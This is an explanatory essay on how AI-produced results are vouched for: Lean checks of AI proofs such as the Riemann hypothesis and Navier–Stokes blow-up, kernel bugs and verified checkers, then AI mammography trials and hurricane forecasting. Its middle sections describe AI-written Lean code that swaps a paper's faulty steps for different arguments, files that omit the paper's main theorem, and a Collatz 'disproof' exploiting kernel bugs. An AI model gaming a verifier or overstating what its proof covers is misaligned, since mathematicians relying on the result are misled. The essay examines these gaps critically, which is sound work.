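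The Riemann hypothesis was much easier because Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users share, already contained a statement of it. According to this statement, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Textbooks also exclude the negative even numbers, where the function has well-understood zeros. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality that arises because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has none at 1. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully vetted this statement.

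Alpöge's release also proves a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements of this generalisation are the release's own, not Mathlib's, and that small details in them matter. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros whose real part is 0, and the statements would have been false with "at least 0" in place of "greater than 0". The communities' certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone vouching for the generalisation would need to have those statements read as well.

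Compiling the code takes a large computer but no mathematical skill. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's code compiled without errors on the day of the release. By the next day dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.

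Code can compile and still prove something other than what it appears to prove. An author, or an AI system, might keep a theorem's familiar name but change a definition it depends on. To rule this out, members of the community wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis, imports only Mathlib and leaves the proof blank. A program called Comparator checked that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. A second tool, written independently, made the same comparison and got the same result. According to Lean's documentation, users also give Comparator a list of permitted axioms. Sutherland found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

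To guard against a kernel bug, the communities had several programs check the proof. They ran the checks on an exported file containing only the proof, so that no hidden program in Alpöge's code could interfere. Third parties had written some of the checkers in different programming languages, which made it less likely that all of them shared the same bug. One independent kernel, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, lean4lean, stopped on five modules that exceeded its default step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Two older checkers produced no verdict because they couldn't handle a type of definition in the proof.

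Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks, so an AI system closely related to the one that helped find the proof also helped check it. This would be worrying if everyone depended on the agent's report, but Sutherland published the files and commands, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main checks.

### What people vouched for and what nobody read

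The communities vouched that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the right one and that Alpöge's code proves it. People had read the statement and compared the results of the programs, but nobody had read the proof. At ten seconds a line, reading it full time would take one person more than 20 years. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The communities did not say whether the argument contains good ideas, and they looked forward to other mathematicians explaining it.

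Mathematicians and AI systems soon began to fill that gap. By 30 November, McBurnett reports, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein had directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, and Jimmie Adriazola had produced a 73-page account that specifies which steps are taken on trust. A mathematician can vouch for more after working through one of these documents. But the Lean check would not reveal errors in an exposition, because the kernel checks only the formal proof.

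The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must keep some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, within itself. Bounded linear operators are rules that move the points of a space around in a well-behaved way. In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude that the answer is no. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long and that the formal version passed machine checking.

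Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. They could therefore vouch for the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and any specialist who doubts them can read the same five pages. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean version, which three kernels accepted. It also confirms that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The check mattered because mathematicians had long known of counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, and even a flawless formal proof about those might not have settled the open question.

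Having both kinds of check is better than having either alone. Specialists would quickly notice if a paper answered the wrong question, but they might miss a subtle slip in a calculation, which a kernel would catch.

### When "checked in Lean" covers less than it seems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers on open problems. Published counts differ, mainly because people counted different things. Buzzard counts 722 papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, and Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that gives 377 results. There are nearly two papers per problem, so many problems presumably came with more than one. The gap between 372 and 377 is harder to explain, though the two sources may have counted at different times or grouped a few papers differently.

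Counts of how much of the release has Lean code need similar care. Buzzard says that about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, while Leech and colleagues say that 42 per cent of the problems came with a complete Lean certificate. They add that, when they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found that for roughly 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a Lean file attached to a paper might easily assume that it covers the main theorem.

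A proof can also pass a check that reveals little. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs in the release and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but says he didn't understand any of them. His work helps to establish that the code is sound, but it can't establish that a file proves the result stated in the accompanying paper.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs needed repairs. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that the Lean checks worked. About 400 papers had no Lean code, so fewer than one per cent of them were withdrawn, and all three withdrawals were due to the same error. The papers with Lean code could easily have had no withdrawals even if that code had been worthless. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust them, but it applies only where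 someone has checked that the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper.

OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, published in December 2026, needs the same care. The conjecture implies that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure as the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim, among other things, that there are infinitely many counterexamples. Someone who vouches for the one counterexample because Lean accepted its proof is not vouching for the papers' other claims.

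### Navier–Stokes: a correct theorem and an unchecked paper

Even when a Lean file does prove a paper's main theorem, its argument may differ from the paper's. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. This means that a fluid acted on by an outside force can start out moving smoothly and stop doing so after a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, which it described as formalising the paper's results.

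Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean code does not faithfully translate the paper. They begin with a simpler example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, and suppose a student wants to prove that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The student factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. Both steps are wrong. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn the faulty argument into a Lean proof, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation. Lean's acceptance of that proof shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't make the student's argument correct.

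They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One of the paper's lemmas concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the solution φ and its derivatives up to order m, using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because its bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5. The paper and the code also give different bounds on a quantity involving the fluid's pressure, and reach them by different methods.

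Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. The extra derivative doesn't harm the main result, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. But the Lean theorem doesn't cover functions that have only m + 4 derivatives, so another mathematician who applies the lemma to one is relying on a written argument that no kernel has checked.

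This kind of mismatch arises because the AI system's task was to produce code that Lean accepts. If a written step is faulty or hard to formalise, replacing it is often the easiest solution, and nothing in the task penalises that. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. That rules out a general method that always works, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as the researchers did, though it takes a long time.

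Alpöge's release couldn't have this problem because it had no paper that could differ from the Lean code. The expositions that have appeared since could differ from it, so anyone who cites an intermediate step from one of them should look for that step in the code.

### Bugs in the kernel and checkers with proofs

People rarely found kernel bugs until 2026, when AI systems became good at finding them. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement, but only if it ran alongside the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways.

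A more serious bug came to light within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain definitions. According to an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers published a fix an hour after his report.

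This bug worked even when people used Comparator. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for 28 July, nanoda did not have the bug, so using it as a second kernel would normally have caught a proof that relied on the bug. But Kumar showed that someone could write a single proof that exploited this bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's release notes also describe another bug for which nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as Lean's own kernel. Checking a proof with two kernels is therefore safer than using one, but it doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct.

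Bugs can also occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying a tiny, worthless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. It was therefore important that the communities also gave the exported proof to other programs after it compiled.

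Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded to these bugs by writing a checker called con-leche. In *Riemann con leche* (2026) he says that Lean's community already encouraged people to write more checkers, and had 36, but that the real solution was a *verified* checker, one proved never to accept a proof of a false statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities used con-leche and a second verified checker, con-ron, on the Riemann proof. The guarantee is relative to set theory, so it would fail only if set theory were inconsistent or something went wrong in checking or running the checker.

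Something still has to check the proof about the checker, so some trust is still needed. But people now need to examine only one fixed proof about one program, and can reuse the result for every theorem the program checks. Experts can spend years on a single proof, which they can't do for each new release of several million lines.

Breitner also considers the fear that AI systems will deliberately exploit kernel bugs when they can't find a real proof. He has not seen one do this unless somebody asked it to. That is reassuring about past proofs, but anyone relying on a new one would do better to run the checks, since they are much less trouble than being fooled by a false proof.

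### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Many mathematicians accept that the checks were thorough but are still dissatisfied. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and share them. They think proofs are special because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle a reader can check a proof alone. Its ideas can also help other mathematicians prove new results.

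Long human proofs are also hard for one person to check, which weakens the point about checking a proof alone. No one can read 17 million lines, but few people have read all of the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills more than 10,000 journal pages. A formal proof also has one advantage, which is that a sceptic can pick any step and see exactly which rule justifies it, whereas De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and tacit assumptions. Readable proofs can still contain errors. A 940-page human proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, and readers using AI found problems in it within hours.

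Their point about ideas is much stronger. On 20 November mathematicians learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which most of them already believed, but they learned almost nothing about why. Still, "empty" seems too harsh for a proof that others could build on so quickly. According to McBurnett, Axiom extended the method to further families of number systems within ten days, though its result still assumes three published theorems.

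One could accept De Toffoli and Duede's definition and refuse to call the Lean code a proof. That would change very little for someone who only needs to rely on the theorem, because the evidence for the theorem would be exactly as good.

Friedman (2026), in *Human skepticism and formal verification*, raises a different objection. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority". Descartes resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it, and by that standard Friedman does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. He sees Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic whom every mathematician learns to answer, first in the classroom and later in seminars. He finds Lean's certificate an unsatisfying substitute for that process, because a mathematician who questions a claim also corrects and sharpens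 her own intuitions.

Friedman is right that most people who accept the Riemann proof are deferring to someone. They haven't run the checkers, and few could judge whether the checkers are any good. But admirers of Tymoczko's Simon had only his word, while a doubter with a large enough computer can rerun the Lean checks or write a new checker. By Hardwig's rule, a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. Here it ends with a file that contains the whole justification, even though nobody holds it all in mind. Nearly all mathematicians also use theorems they have never checked, so by Friedman's standard they don't know most of the mathematics they use.

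Hales gives the best reason to be content with reliability. He values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Someone who uses a theorem to guarantee that an algorithm works needs the theorem to be true but usually does not need to understand its proof. After Hales submitted his original proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, a team of referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check all of the computer calculations. Hales then led the project that produced the formal proof.

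*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) is about what mathematicians should reward, which Hales's argument doesn't cover. Tao observes that people who worked on a problem for years also used to develop new techniques and train students, so the community could reward solutions and expect these other benefits to follow. AI systems can now supply solutions without those benefits. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can check them, write them up readably, referee them and incorporate them into textbooks. He therefore wants to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting existing proofs.

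Tao does not think polished writing is enough in a proof, because AI-written proofs can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. Tao suggests that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified". Some conferences have begun to require authors to explain their work.

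This is compatible with what Hales says, because a proof can be incomplete without being doubtful. In November 2026 the Riemann proof was incomplete by Tao's standard, but there was already excellent evidence that the theorem was true. A number theorist could safely use the theorem to deduce a bound on the distribution of prime numbers. She could not yet have told a student which idea makes the proof work, and the checkers' logs would not have helped her.

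## Measuring a machine against human analysts

A formal proof contains its own justification, so a program can check it. But when a neural network flags a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as suspicious, nobody can confirm that the woman has cancer by going through the network's steps. Instead, testers run the network on many mammograms for which they already know whether the woman had cancer, and count its mistakes. Radiologists make mistakes too, so the count is most useful when compared with the radiologists' count for the same women.

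### Setting up the test

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google network on mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services, and had to make several decisions before they could count anything.

The researchers first had to define the kind of case to include. They chose women aged 50 to 70 who had come for routine screening, and left out those with breast implants or without the standard four images. Exclusions like these limit the cases for which anyone can vouch for the machine. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same network, had to exclude 8.7 per cent of women for such reasons, and a hospital would still need people to read their mammograms.

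Testers also need a reference standard, meaning the answers they treat as correct. Kelly and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if her records showed a diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram, which covers the three years between British screenings plus some delay. They generally counted a woman as healthy only if a later screening was clear. They acknowledge that this requirement may have excluded some women who were too poor or too busy to attend regularly.

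Neither the machine nor the people should see the answers in advance. Kelly and colleagues replaced any woman whose images had been used to train the network, and used a separate group of women to set the score threshold for flagging a mammogram. The radiologists' decisions came from old records, so the radiologists had made them before anyone knew which women would develop cancer.

The radiologists had one advantage, because they could often compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones and the network could not. At first screenings, where there were no earlier mammograms to compare, the network flagged 7.1 per cent of women, compared with 11.8 per cent for the first radiologist, and found at least as many cancers.

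Kelly and colleagues also decided beforehand what would count as a good result. They would call the network "non-inferior" if the data ruled out its being more than five percentage points worse than the first radiologist in either sensitivity or specificity.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Testers should report both, because a single accuracy figure can be almost meaningless. If one woman in 100 has cancer, a program that clears everybody is right 99 per cent of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

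A woman whom the network has flagged wants to know how likely she is to have cancer. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 1 per cent of them have cancer, and the network has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent.

- Of the 100 women with cancer, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 women without cancer, it flags 5 per cent, which is 495.
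- It therefore raises 585 alarms, of which 90 are correct. The positive predictive value is 90 ÷ 585, or about 15 per cent.

The negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who do not have cancer, is 99.9 per cent. Both this value and the share of alarms that are correct depend on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients had cancer, two in three of the same network's alarms would be correct. Someone who vouches for a network's alarms therefore has to say where the hospital will use it.

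A predictive value of 15 per cent is fairly close to that of human screening, so it isn't necessarily a failure. Warren and colleagues found that when two people read each mammogram and others settled the doubtful cases, 18 per cent of the women they recalled had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

Sensitivity also trades off against specificity. A hospital can make a network more sensitive by lowering the score at which it flags a mammogram, but the network will then flag more healthy women. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the network had a sensitivity of 54.1 per cent and the first radiologist 43.7 per cent. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers that nobody could have seen on the original mammogram. The network's specificity was slightly worse, at 94.3 per cent compared with 95.2. Because almost all the women were healthy, that gap of 0.9 points amounts to about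 1,000 more false alarms. The network also flagged about 200 more of the women with cancer. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which the test didn't measure.

### Why human labels cap the score

Asking a radiologist to label each mammogram and counting how often the network's labels match is much quicker than waiting 39 months for the answers. But the radiologist's mistakes then count as correct answers, so the network is marked wrong when it avoids them.

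Suppose a reference radiologist classifies mammograms as cancer or no cancer and is right 90 per cent of the time. A network is right 97 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the radiologist's. Because there are only two possible answers, the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. A second radiologist is also right 90 per cent of the time but tends to misread the same mammograms as the first, so both radiologists are wrong in 8 per cent of all cases.

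| Compared with the reference radiologist | Network | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 87.3% | 88% |
| Both wrong | 0.3% | 8% |
| Agreement | 87.6% | 96% |
| Actually right | 97% | 90% |

Even a perfect network would agree with the first radiologist's readings, which serve as the reference, only 90 per cent of the time, because the other 10 per cent are wrong. It would score lower than the second radiologist, who agrees with the first more often though less accurate than the network. Training the network to score higher on this measure would in effect teach it to copy the first radiologist's mistakes.

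A simple correction for this assumes that the reference's errors are independent of those of whoever or whatever is being measured. If the reference is right with probability *r* and the network with probability *m*, their rate of agreement is then *a* = *rm* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*). Solving for *m* gives (*a* + *r* − 1) ÷ (2*r* − 1), which correctly returns 97 per cent for the network. For the second radiologist it returns 107.5 per cent, which is impossible and shows that the errors weren't independent. A smaller overlap in errors would be harder to spot. If the two radiologists were wrong together in 4 per cent of cases, they would agree in 88 per cent, and the formula would put the second radiologist's accuracy at a believable 97.5 per cent instead of the true 90.

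The correction therefore requires knowing how far the errors overlap, which nobody can measure without a better reference. A panel of radiologists can correct a slip by one member, but not an error that most of them share. Shared errors are probably common, because radiologists learn from similar images and all have trouble seeing tumours in dense breast tissue. The assumption that the reference is right 90 per cent of the time may also be too high for cases where cancer is present. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected only about 70 per cent of cancers, even though two readers examined each mammogram.

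### From agreement to confirmed cancers

A biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a sample of tissue, gives a better answer than a radiologist's label because it doesn't depend on how anyone read the mammogram. But radiologists decide who has a biopsy. If they miss a cancer, the woman doesn't have one, and they record her mammogram as healthy. A network that flags the mammogram will appear to have raised a false alarm.

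In Warren and colleagues' study, the two original readers together flagged 100 per cent of the cancers found by the original screening, because a cancer was listed only if at least one of them had flagged it. When the network replaced the second reader, the pair flagged 99.1 per cent. The network could at best have matched the second reader on this list.

Later diagnoses reversed the result. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next screening is due. The two human readers had flagged 15.4 per cent of the women who went on to have one, while the first reader and the network together had flagged 32.4 per cent. For cancers that the next screening found three years later, the figures were 12.8 and 34.0 per cent.

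The choice of reference standard can change a network's score more than improving the network would. Kelly and colleagues report that, on the same mammograms, their network's sensitivity was 91.3 per cent if they counted only cancers found at the original screening, and 54.1 per cent if they counted all those found within 39 months. A hospital comparing two products scored against different standards might easily buy the wrong one.

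Scoring a network by what happens later can also mislead, because the network may flag a woman for the wrong reason and get credit when she develops cancer elsewhere in the breast. Warren and colleagues found that the network flagged 27 per cent of women with interval cancers, but marked the right place in only 16 per cent. Some of the other flags may have been luck, since the network also flagged about 6 per cent of healthy women. A radiologist who looks at the wrong place is likely to dismiss the alarm, so testers should report where the network placed its marks as well as how many women it flagged.

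Not all interval cancers result from reading errors. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17 per cent of the cancers had plainly been missed, 41 per cent had left no sign on the images, and the rest had shown only slight signs. Some cancers grow quickly after a screening, so no reader, human or machine, could eliminate interval cancers.

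### What the MASAI trial found

To learn what happens when doctors act on a network's alarms, researchers have to use it on real patients, because old records can't show this. The largest completed trial to do so is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran within Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a commercial AI program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

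MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't provide an accuracy figure for the software alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) sets out the trial's results in the order they appeared. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Among all the women, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologists in the AI group also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

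These were confirmed cancers, but finding more of them isn't always good, because some would never have caused any harm. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and treating such a cancer harms the woman without benefiting her. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, this rate should fall. The measure also avoids the problem with biopsies, because an interval cancer is found without anyone having flagged the mammogram. And because women were assigned to groups at random, the researchers could compare the two rates without knowing which cancers had been visible.

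Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided to call the AI group's screening non-inferior if they could rule out a 20 per cent rise in interval cancers, which would be a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the confidence interval is just below that limit.

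Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group had 82 interval cancers, 12 per cent fewer than the control group's 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also describes the reduction as non-significant. The AI group also had fewer large and fewer invasive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues present those comparisons only as descriptions. Someone vouching for this kind of screening can say that it is very unlikely to be much worse than two radiologists and takes far less of their time, but the trial doesn't establish that it prevents interval cancers.

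Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. It rose mainly because screening in the AI group found about 75 more cancers, while only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later. The control group's next screening would probably find many of the extra cancers, and finding them sooner may well help. Others may be overdiagnoses, which would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

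Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), adds that the trial covered one country, one AI program, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. More evidence will come from a trial England launched in November 2026, which should include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

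Researchers can also check a machine with a better instrument instead of waiting for women to fall ill. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, which invited women whose mammograms had looked clear but whose AI risk scores were in the top 6.9 per cent. Half of those who agreed to take part had an MRI scan, which can reveal tumours that a mammogram doesn't show. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the women who had the scan. This impressive result is mostly about MRI. Both groups had high AI scores, so comparing them can't show how much better the scores were than choosing women at random.

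### Strange errors

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue that we should not necessarily trust a machine more than a doctor, even if ideal tests show that it makes fewer mistakes. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 judgments out of 1,000 and an AI system that is right in 990. The oncologist judges that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, but the AI system classifies her as ineligible. If only reliability mattered, the AI system's answer would be better justified.

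Rathkopf and Heinrichs build on Humphreys's objection that egregious errors count separately, and borrow his example of Roger, who is excellent at recognising photographs of cubes but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who saw this would begin to wonder whether Roger knew what a cube was, although his score would hardly have changed. People don't normally make such mistakes, so when we judge a doctor by her record, we assume that her errors are of a familiar kind. We can't assume this of a neural network, which may fail where no person would, so equal error rates need not justify equal trust.

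Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error as one that results from details of the input that people can't see or would think irrelevant, and that people who knew the right answer would find radically wrong. In one example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Networks also make such errors with unaltered photographs. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think strange errors are practically impossible to predict, because networks and people group things by different similarities.

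Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that an answer to a yes-or-no question can be radically wrong, and they worry more about medical systems that choose among hundreds of diagnoses. Still, a network could miss a tumour that any radiologist would notice at a glance, and a patient would be right to find that disturbing.

One could reply that human errors are poorly understood too. Radiologists sometimes look straight at a visible tumour and miss it, and they can't explain why. Sánchez reports that the evidence doesn't fit a popular explanation of diagnostic errors, that doctors rely on quick intuition instead of thinking slowly. Gaps in knowledge seem to matter about as much as biases, and attempts to train doctors out of their biases have had mixed results. If unexplained errors were a reason to distrust machines, they would also be a reason to distrust doctors.

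This reply is right about explanation, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs need only claim that we can anticipate human errors, not that we understand them. A hospital knows that radiologists get tired and that dense tissue hides tumours, so it can arrange shorter shifts or a second reader without a theory of why people make mistakes. It can't make similar plans for errors it has no way of imagining. The familiarity of human errors also has a drawback, because a second radiologist is likely to repeat the errors that seem natural to the first.

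In the chemotherapy example, the oncologist makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases and the AI system makes 10. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree in 60 cases per 1,000, and the AI system is right in 50 of those. If they make some of the same mistakes, it is right in an even larger proportion of their disagreements. Without further information about the patient, the strangeness of the AI system's errors would justify following the oncologist only if those errors were on average more than five times as harmful as hers.

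Testers can sort errors by severity to check whether a machine misses more serious cases than human analysts do. Kelly and colleagues did something similar when they calculated the effect of replacing the second radiologist with the network. The new pair would have missed 40 cancers that the two radiologists had flagged, and flagged 231 that the radiologists had missed. Of the 40, 88 per cent were of a high-risk type, compared with 93 per cent of the 231. There is no sign that the network was trading dangerous cancers for harmless ones, though its errors may have been strange in other ways.

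Humphreys suggested a stricter remedy of accepting a network only if none of its answers could ever be further from the truth than an agreed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that this would work. Testers could say only that they hadn't yet found an answer beyond the limit. The rule might also reject an accurate network in favour of a less accurate one whose mistakes looked more normal, which would harm more patients.

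The argument is strongest when conditions change. Kelly and colleagues found that their network flagged 6.3 per cent of women screened on an older X-ray machine and 10.9 per cent of those screened on a newer model from the same manufacturer. They later ran the network at two London services without letting it affect care. It flagged 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women, while the first readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The newer machines were probably only part of the reason, since the women and the readers' habits had also changed. Still, few people would have guessed that a new model of X-ray machine could matter so much. The arithmetic about the oncologist depends on both error rates still holding for the patient in question.

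Kelly and colleagues noticed the excess of alarms within about two weeks and raised the score at which the network flagged a mammogram. They could notice it that quickly because anyone can count alarms as they happen. If the change had made the network miss more cancers, the number of alarms might have looked normal, and the first evidence would have come months or years later, when cancers were found in women who had been told their mammograms were clear.

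## Assessing a machine where no human can do the analysis

Radiologists can give a second opinion on a mammogram, but there are other analyses that people can't do, or do much worse than the machine. Scoring the machine by its agreement with people would then partly measure their mistakes, so testers need another source of right answers. They can wait to see whether a predicted event happens, run an experiment or build cases whose answers they already know. If none of these is possible, they can compare the machine with another one that works differently.

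### Waiting to see where the hurricane goes

It is easy to check a five-day hurricane forecast once the five days have passed, but much harder to explain how Google DeepMind's model produces one. Michigan Public (2025) quotes James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, as saying that AI models find relationships in past weather that a person could not extract. Google DeepMind's own *WeatherNext* (2026) describes it as an open question why the model forecasts storms so accurately from data on a coarse grid, with points 28 kilometres apart.

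The center marks its own forecasts and the computer models' in the same way, which Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain. After each storm, staff work out its "best track" from the observations. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same moment. Because some storms are easier to forecast than others, the center also calculates skill:

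skill = 100 × (*b* − *f*) ÷ *b*

Here *f* is the forecast's error and *b* is the error of a simple program that uses only the storm's recent motion and how past storms moved. If the simple program misses by 200 nautical miles and the forecast misses by 60, the forecast has a skill of 70 per cent.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, by 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30 per cent better than the center's official ones at five days. The two were about equally good at forecasting storm strength. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model's track forecasts were still better in October. Three days before Hurricane Isaias reached Florida, the model predicted the time of landfall to within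 a few hours, while the main European and American physics-based systems predicted it at least a day too late.

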